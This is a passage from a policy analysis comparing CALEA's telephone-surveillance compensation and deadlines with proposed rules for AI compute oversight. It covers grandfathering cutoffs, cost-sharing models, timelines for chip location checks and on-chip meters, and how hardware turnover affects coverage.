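The second premise was false in CALEA's early years, when carriers had to buy new switches before anyone sold compliant ones. A cutoff for data centers would be fairer if it came when the first suitable product went on sale, but companies could then rush to buy equipment before that date. CALEA's cutoff came ten weeks after its enactment. The four large companies alone spend $725 billion a year, or about $139 billion every ten weeks. If the government had to pay for modifications costing 0.1 percent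 of one year's purchases, it would owe $725 million.

The third premise can be tested by supposing that Congress chose January 1, 2028.

Suppose a provider installs 10,000 accelerators in 2026 and updates their firmware, the built-in software that runs them, in 2028. Under a rule like the one the FBI proposed for telephone switches in 2001, the accelerators' protected status would depend on whether the update made surveillance harder. A security fix would not end that status, but an update that let customers encrypt their work so that the provider could not see it might. Many customers would want that encryption for good reasons, and the rule would discourage it.

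Suppose the chip designer includes a location check in the same update at no charge. The provider only has to test it and take the cluster out of service for, say, eight hours. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, the provider loses $240,000 in revenue, or $24 per accelerator. Under CALEA's approach, the government would owe this money, and the provider could leave the check switched off until the government paid. Wireline carriers did this with free CALEA software. Congress could avoid the problem by paying only for work that a provider would not otherwise do, so it would pay nothing for a capability that arrives in a routine update.

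In 2028, after the cutoff, the provider adds another 10,000 accelerators to the same building. If accelerators were classified separately, as switches were under CALEA, the first 10,000 would count as old and the second 10,000 as new. This works for location checks, since each chip has its own location. It works badly for usage records, because one training job could run across both halves while the records covered only one. Customer identification does not depend on the equipment, since the provider has to check each customer once, whichever accelerators the customer rents.

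The new license rule handles expansion differently by adding up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. Two linked sites, each supplying 400 H100s to a Chinese company, would together exceed the threshold, though neither would alone. The rule also applies regardless of when the chips were installed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center that already provided this much computing power to restricted companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. A data center that starts providing it later needs a license even if its chips are years old.

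Grandfathering makes little sense for such a duty, because the company can comply by turning away a customer and has no hardware to modify. The 90 days still mean lost revenue for companies that accepted customers lawfully, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify even for the 90 days.

A small provider might rent space and power from a landlord, lease 500 accelerators from a finance company, and sell computing time to local businesses. The cutoff date doesn't determine whether the provider, the landlord or the finance company should pay. Katten told anyone who owns, operates, finances or supplies hardware to data centers abroad that the new rule might affect them, which shows how many parties a single installation can involve.

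The landlord does not know the customers and cannot change the firmware. The finance company owns the chips but does not run them. Only the provider can both check customers and update the firmware, so it should have the duty, even though it may be the poorest of the three. A fair rule would also have to cover what happens when the lease ends. Under the FBI's reading of CALEA, an old switch counted as new once it moved into another carrier's network. If an AI rule worked the same way, chips that the finance company took back and leased to someone else would lose their protection as old equipment, because of a contract the first provider could not control.

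A cutoff date is enough to determine whether a chip is grandfathered if the chip stays in one place with one owner. In other cases, Congress would have to specify the equipment, capability and company it meant. Those details matter less if providers replace their accelerators every few years, because they will soon have nothing left to grandfather.

### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States has split costs by date again since CALEA. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, the FCC pays smaller carriers to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers it considers national security threats. The program covers equipment that a carrier obtained by June 30, 2020. Congress limited it to carriers with ten million or fewer customers, so larger carriers pay for themselves.

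In September 2020 the FCC reported that carriers expected to spend about $1.8 billion. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion that December and made more carriers eligible. Carriers then applied for about $5.6 billion, and in July 2022 the FCC accepted about $4.98 billion as reasonable. It gave priority to carriers with no more than two million customers, but could pay them only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs.

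A carrier had one year from its first payment to finish the work, and the FCC could extend the deadline by up to six months at a time. Many carriers asked for extensions because they could not afford to replace a whole network with two-fifths of the money. In December 2024, almost five years after the Act, Congress let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion more, which covered the gap.

The FCC's program went much like CALEA, for which about four-fifths of the money arrived after the original deadline. In each case Congress set a sum before it knew the cost, and the companies waited for the rest. The FCC's program was better in one respect, since it required carriers to submit cost estimates for review before paying them, whereas CALEA's largest payments went to manufacturers that would not show their costs.

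Replacing a network is much more expensive than adding a function to it, so the amounts in the Huawei program are a poor guide to data centers. The order of events is more useful. If Congress wants the government to pay for existing accelerators, it should collect detailed estimates from providers before it sets the sum and the deadline. The program also shows that public money can go to small companies without going to large ones. For data centers, that would help the providers with the strongest claim to aid and leave out the four companies whose spending makes the total look so affordable.

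### Britain's contribution rule

In Britain, the government contributes to these costs regardless of date. Section 249 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the country's main surveillance law, requires it to have arrangements for telecommunications operators to receive "an appropriate contribution" toward the cost of complying. The contribution can vary from case to case but "must never be nil". The responsible minister decides the amount and may require an audit of the operator's claim.

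The British government can also order an operator to maintain a technical capability, much as CALEA requires by statute. Before giving that order, the minister must consider the likely benefits, the number of users affected, technical feasibility, and cost. The government knows at that point that it will pay at least part of the cost. During the debates on the bill, ministers said they intended to keep meeting operators' reasonable costs, but they declined to promise full payment in the Act itself.

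Splitting the cost gives both the provider and the government a reason to keep it down. Suppose a provider has to spend $10 million adding usage records to an existing data center and the government pays 40 percent. The provider still pays $6 million, so it will look for a cheaper design, and the agency has to find $4 million, so it will consider more carefully whether to ask. The provider would lose its incentive to save money under full reimbursement, as would the agency if the provider paid everything.

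The weakness is the word "appropriate", because the government could contribute one pound and still satisfy the ban on paying nothing. An operator that thinks its share is unfair has to negotiate with the government that gave the order. The orders are usually secret, so outsiders cannot easily compare what different operators receive. An American version for compute providers would need a published percentage, a higher percentage for small companies, and a rule making the audit compulsory for chip designers as well as providers.

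## How quickly such capabilities could be installed

A provider cannot install an oversight capability until someone has defined it, built it and put it on sale, no matter who pays for it. CALEA's timetable was 67 months: about 37 until the industry published its standard, 24 for development and 6 for installation. Many carriers then took years to switch the software on.

### CALEA's stages applied to computing

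| Stage | Time under CALEA | What could make it faster for compute | What could make it slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the capability | About 37 months | Congress can require a method that already exists | Companies and foreign customers may dispute what the checks would reveal |
| Development | 18 to 24 months | A few companies design most accelerators | Changes to the chip itself take years |
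| Installation | Six months | One software update can reach thousands of accelerators | Many accelerators are abroad or belong to small owners |
| Activation and use | Six years or more for some switches | Providers replace equipment quickly | BIS has few resources to act on the results |

Defining the capability took more than half of the 67 months, so shortening that step could save the most time. The Chip Security Act, the pending bill on location checks for exported AI chips, would not require an industry standard first. The original text, in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), calls for location verification using "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Companies could therefore use existing techniques, but they could still argue about what is feasible. Trade associations want years of review and testing at global scale first, according to *The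 Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. That dispute could last as long as the one over the J-Standard.

Far fewer companies should be involved in development and installation than in 1998. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, whereas about 1,400 carriers asked for CALEA extensions in 2000. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Google and Amazon also run data centers, so unlike telephone carriers, they would not have to wait for a separate manufacturer for their own chips.

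The five largest owners would probably be the easiest to supervise. Smugglers are more likely to use small resellers and obscure data centers abroad, where American regulators have less power.

BIS would also need staff and systems to examine location reports, just as police needed recording rooms before they could use a CALEA wiretap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, July 2026) found that a small budget and outdated technology were already hampering BIS's checks. Avellar did not expect the administration's $450 million request for fiscal 2027 to solve these problems. She favored methods in which exporters or independent auditors do much of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting auditors.

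### Records and customer checks

Providers could supply usage records soonest because they already keep them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 oversight mechanisms on a four-point scale:

- Currently deployable: a working prototype or product exists.
- Near-term: the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- Requires R&D: the mechanism is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
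- Speculative: nobody has a clear way to build it.

Ansari rated cloud providers' billing and operating records as currently deployable. Providers already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, on which accelerators, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. A law would mainly have to specify the records' format, how long providers must keep them, and who may see them.

Interpreting the records is harder. In one test that Ansari describes, software identified AI training jobs from such data with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The customers in that test were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who are.

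Customer checks received a near-term rating. A provider can identify its own customers fairly easily, but it cannot see what they rent elsewhere. If a rule required a report at 10 million chip-hours and a warning at 5 million, a customer could buy 2 million from each of five providers without triggering even the warning.

Avellar lists a stricter customer check among the methods that could work within about a year. Exporters would use specialized software to search corporate filings for hidden owners and links to restricted companies. This can screen buyers before a sale but cannot monitor them afterward.

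A year is plausible for the technical work. The Commerce Department estimated that setting up an identification program would take 274 hours, or about seven weeks for one employee. The law may take longer. The 2023 executive order on AI, which called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, is a weak precedent because President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and the department does not seem to have finished the rule. Ansari nevertheless treats the order as a working precedent.

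The newer rule on remote access took less time. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described growing congressional interest in restricting cloud access to advanced chips. BIS had a rule in force by November 19. The rule relied on existing export law, so BIS did not have to wait for a new statute.

### Accelerators already installed

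Some installed accelerators could support location checks without new hardware. Modern GPUs can prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key that the designer embeds in the processor. In a ping-based check, this key prevents another chip closer to the server from answering in the GPU's place. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, companies already use the identity feature commercially, and researchers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100.

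In December 2025 Nvidia also presented a similar product, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia's location software measures how long a chip takes to communicate with the company's servers and can indicate which country the chip is in. Nvidia markets the product as a management tool that customers can choose to install, and a smuggler presumably would not. Many wireline carriers had free CALEA software and did not switch it on, so the existence of Nvidia's product is good evidence about how long such software takes to develop but poor evidence about whether customers would use it.

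Published estimates range from six months to a year. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, of as little as six months for checks that use features the chips already have. Avellar, also writing for IAPS, lists location checks among the methods that could work in about a year. Both estimates depend on existing hardware and the chip designer's cooperation. They are shorter than CALEA's 18 to 24 months of software development, mainly because the chips already have the necessary feature.

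Providers would want to stagger installation to avoid interrupting every cluster at once. A provider updating one cluster a week would need ten weeks to update ten clusters. Testing would take additional time, which could be considerable, as it was for SBC with its CALEA software.

These checks have several limits:

- A check cannot locate a chip that is in a warehouse or in transit, as Avellar notes.
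- Checks that run only in software or firmware are easier to deceive than ones built into tamper-proof hardware, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, from a think tank that supports the bill. It argues that deceiving them for thousands of chips in a large data center would still be difficult.
- Some chips predate the identity feature, and others operate without a permanent network connection. For offline chips, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests periodic reauthorization and inspections.
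- Smuggled chips may be out of reach. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, and their owners have no reason to install an update.

### Functions that need new chips

Some functions would require a new chip design. An on-chip meter, for example, would count the operations an accelerator performs and could stop it at a licensed limit. Ansari put this in the "requires R&D" category and cited a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, followed by four years for them to become sufficiently widespread. That totals five and a half to eight years, and even the low end is about as long as CALEA's 67-month timetable. Transformer gives two to three years for changes to a chip's architecture, which is within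 the estimated range for development.

Ansari compared three designs:

1. **Many small locks.** Each would contain fewer than 40,000 transistors and would allow part of the chip to work only while it held a valid license. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Having so many makes the system hard to disable all at once, but each lock is physically exposed.
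2. **A separate guard processor.** It would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure and inspect everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. It would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip, and an attacker would have only one thing to defeat.
3. **Existing performance counters.** The H100 already counts operations. Using those counters would be cheapest, but their designers intended them for debugging, and firmware can access them.

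The third design could arrive much sooner than the other two. It might be good enough for American cloud companies that, like the telephone carriers, have no intention of cheating, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty between rival governments. The estimates for the other designs are little more than informed guesses, since Ansari found no working prototypes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that many of the necessary components are common in ordinary computing, but that researchers still have to adapt them, protect them from tampering, and keep them from interfering with AI training.

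### How soon new equipment outweighs old

A function that exists only in new chips becomes useful as those chips replace or outnumber the old ones. Suppose total installed computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year and nobody retires any equipment. After *t* years the total is *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times what it was on the cutoff date, so equipment from before the cutoff makes up 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> of it. If *g* is 2.5, the old share is 16 percent after two years and 2.6 percent after four.

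Some published growth rates measure the computing power added each quarter, and others measure the total. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total grows at the same rate, because it is the sum of the additions. Epoch AI's most recent figure for growth in compute capacity, from November 2026, is 2.6 times in a year. Its average for the total since 2022 is 3.3 times a year.

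| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows 3.3 times a year | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Total grows 2.6 times a year | 38% | 15% | 6% | 2.2% |
| Total grows 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% | 2.6% |
| Yearly additions stop growing | 63% | 45% | 36% | 29% |

The last row assumes growth of 2.5 times a year until the cutoff, and that companies then add the same amount of computing power every year. Even with that slowdown, the old equipment would be less than half of the total after two years.

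Telephone switches were replaced much more slowly. At the five wireline carriers in the 2006 audit, at least 76 percent of switches dated from before 1995, so the government's refusal to pay for old equipment left a large gap. The same refusal would leave a much smaller gap in computing, which is why *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governing new chips matters more than reaching every old one.

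The comparison slightly favors computing because it counts switches for telephone networks but computing power for data centers. Each new generation of chips is more powerful, so the number of chips grows more slowly than their total power. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom, which helps Google make its accelerators, shipped about 65 percent more of them than in the second quarter, with twice the total computing power. If total power grew 2.5 times a year and each year's chips were 1.4 times as powerful as the last, the original chips would still be about 31 percent of all chips after two years. That share would matter to an inspector who has to visit or update individual chips.

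The calculation also has to start when every new chip sold has the function. If Congress passed a law in January 2027 and development took 18 months, new chips would start shipping with the function in mid-2028, and equipment without it would fall to 15 percent of the total in mid-2030. If development took four years, the drop to 15 percent would come in January 2033. Designers also keep selling old models after new ones appear. In January 2026 the H100, by then more than three years old, still accounted for some of Nvidia's AI revenue, though less than 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A rule would have to cover all chips sold after a set date, because a rule covering only new models would let designers keep selling old ones.

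### Objections to the turnover argument

A small share can still be a lot of chips. The same report put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. One percent of that is 150,000 H100s, each of which can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Running at a third of full speed, they could finish a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, in about four months. If the worry is that somebody could train a dangerous model in secret, the old chips remain a problem until they wear out, however much compute is added elsewhere.

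Better algorithms strengthen this objection. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that decline probably came from cheaper hardware, but old chips benefit from the rest. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a chip could do 81 times as much useful work after four years. New chips would benefit too, so the old chips' share of the total would stay the same.

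For some work, old chips' share of capacity falls faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. It based the estimate on chip performance and sales, so the difference seems to come from newer chips being better at this work. At that rate, old chips would provide 22 percent of the capacity to run agents after one year.

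Growth could also slow. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5 times a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach the sales figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that a faster buildout would require dramatic economic changes.

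A shortage would also encourage owners to keep old chips. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Many chips are on long contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that those OpenAI rents stay in use for several years. Assuming that no chips are retired is therefore reasonable over two to four years. It also makes the estimates cautious, since retiring old chips would reduce their share further.

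### The compliance periods now on offer

The Chip Security Act originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) changed this to one year. The 180 days would have left no slack even under the IAPS estimate of six months. One year matches Avellar's estimate. It is far too short for new hardware, but the bill doesn't require any, because it refers to techniques that are currently feasible.

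The bill would require the mechanism to be in place before a company exports a chip, so a designer that missed the date would lose foreign sales. CALEA had no such built-in penalty. It relied on lawsuits, and the FBI had filed none as of 2006. The bill would not cover chips already abroad unless someone re-exported them or transferred them to a new owner.

Congress had still not passed it in early December 2026. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who put the chance of Congress passing at least a couple of the pending chip measures as high as 65 percent. The compliance period now in force is the 90 days in the BIS rule on remote access, and no published estimate suggests that 90 days would be enough to add a function to a chip.

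### Designing a deadline

CALEA's record suggests four ways of designing a deadline for compute, all of which have drawbacks.

Congress could set the deadline at, say, 12 months after a technical standard is published, so that companies would not have to build to an unfinished one. CALEA's original deadline arrived ten months after the J-Standard. However, whoever writes the standard would then control the deadline. An industry group would benefit from writing slowly, and an agency might keep adding requirements. The FCC avoided this with broadband by setting a fixed period of 18 months and, as the Congressional Research Service reported, did not plan to intervene in standard-setting. Congress could combine the two approaches by setting the deadline at 12 months after the standard or 30 months after enactment, whichever came first. The fixed date might still arrive before any compliant equipment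 was on sale, as it did in October 1998.

The capabilities could be required in stages. Providers could hand over usage records within months, run location checks after a year, and add on-chip functions once someone has built them. One carrier suggested a similar approach for CALEA. The Chip Security Act is partly staged. It would require location checks and then have the Commerce Department study additional methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

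Companies fear that the list of requirements would keep growing. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which gives the view of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, objects that a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could require reports on what customers run. The fear has some basis. The bill rules out kill switches, but its co-sponsor Bill Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That bill would require each advanced processor to verify a license before connecting. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by listing the stages in the statute, but it would then have to predict which methods will work.

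**Capping extensions.** Renewable two-year extensions would do much more harm in computing than they did under CALEA. If total computing power grew 2.5 times a year, equipment installed during a two-year extension would make up 84 percent of the total by the end. Extensions should therefore cover only equipment that a provider already owned on the cutoff date, as the FCC eventually decided for CALEA in 2006. A strict cap would be unfair to a provider whose chip designer was late in delivering the required capability, since the provider might have to shut down working accelerators during a shortage. Congress could make the designer liable for the delay, but that would be difficult where the designer is also the only practical supplier.

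CALEA did not require reports of compliance, and the Chip Security Act would also leave the government without a count of compliant equipment. Under the bill, as described in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026), chipmakers would notify the government when they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Those reports would not show how many chips have working checks. A better measure would be the share of a provider's accelerators that had passed a location check in the previous 90 days, because it would reveal software that had been installed but never used, a common problem with CALEA.

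The reports would be sensitive because a list of unchecked chips would help smugglers. They would also be only as reliable as the companies that wrote them. Ansari notes that governments already depend on companies' own figures for the computing power used in training and cannot independently verify them. Auditors could check a sample, but BIS would first have to set up the accreditation system that Avellar describes.
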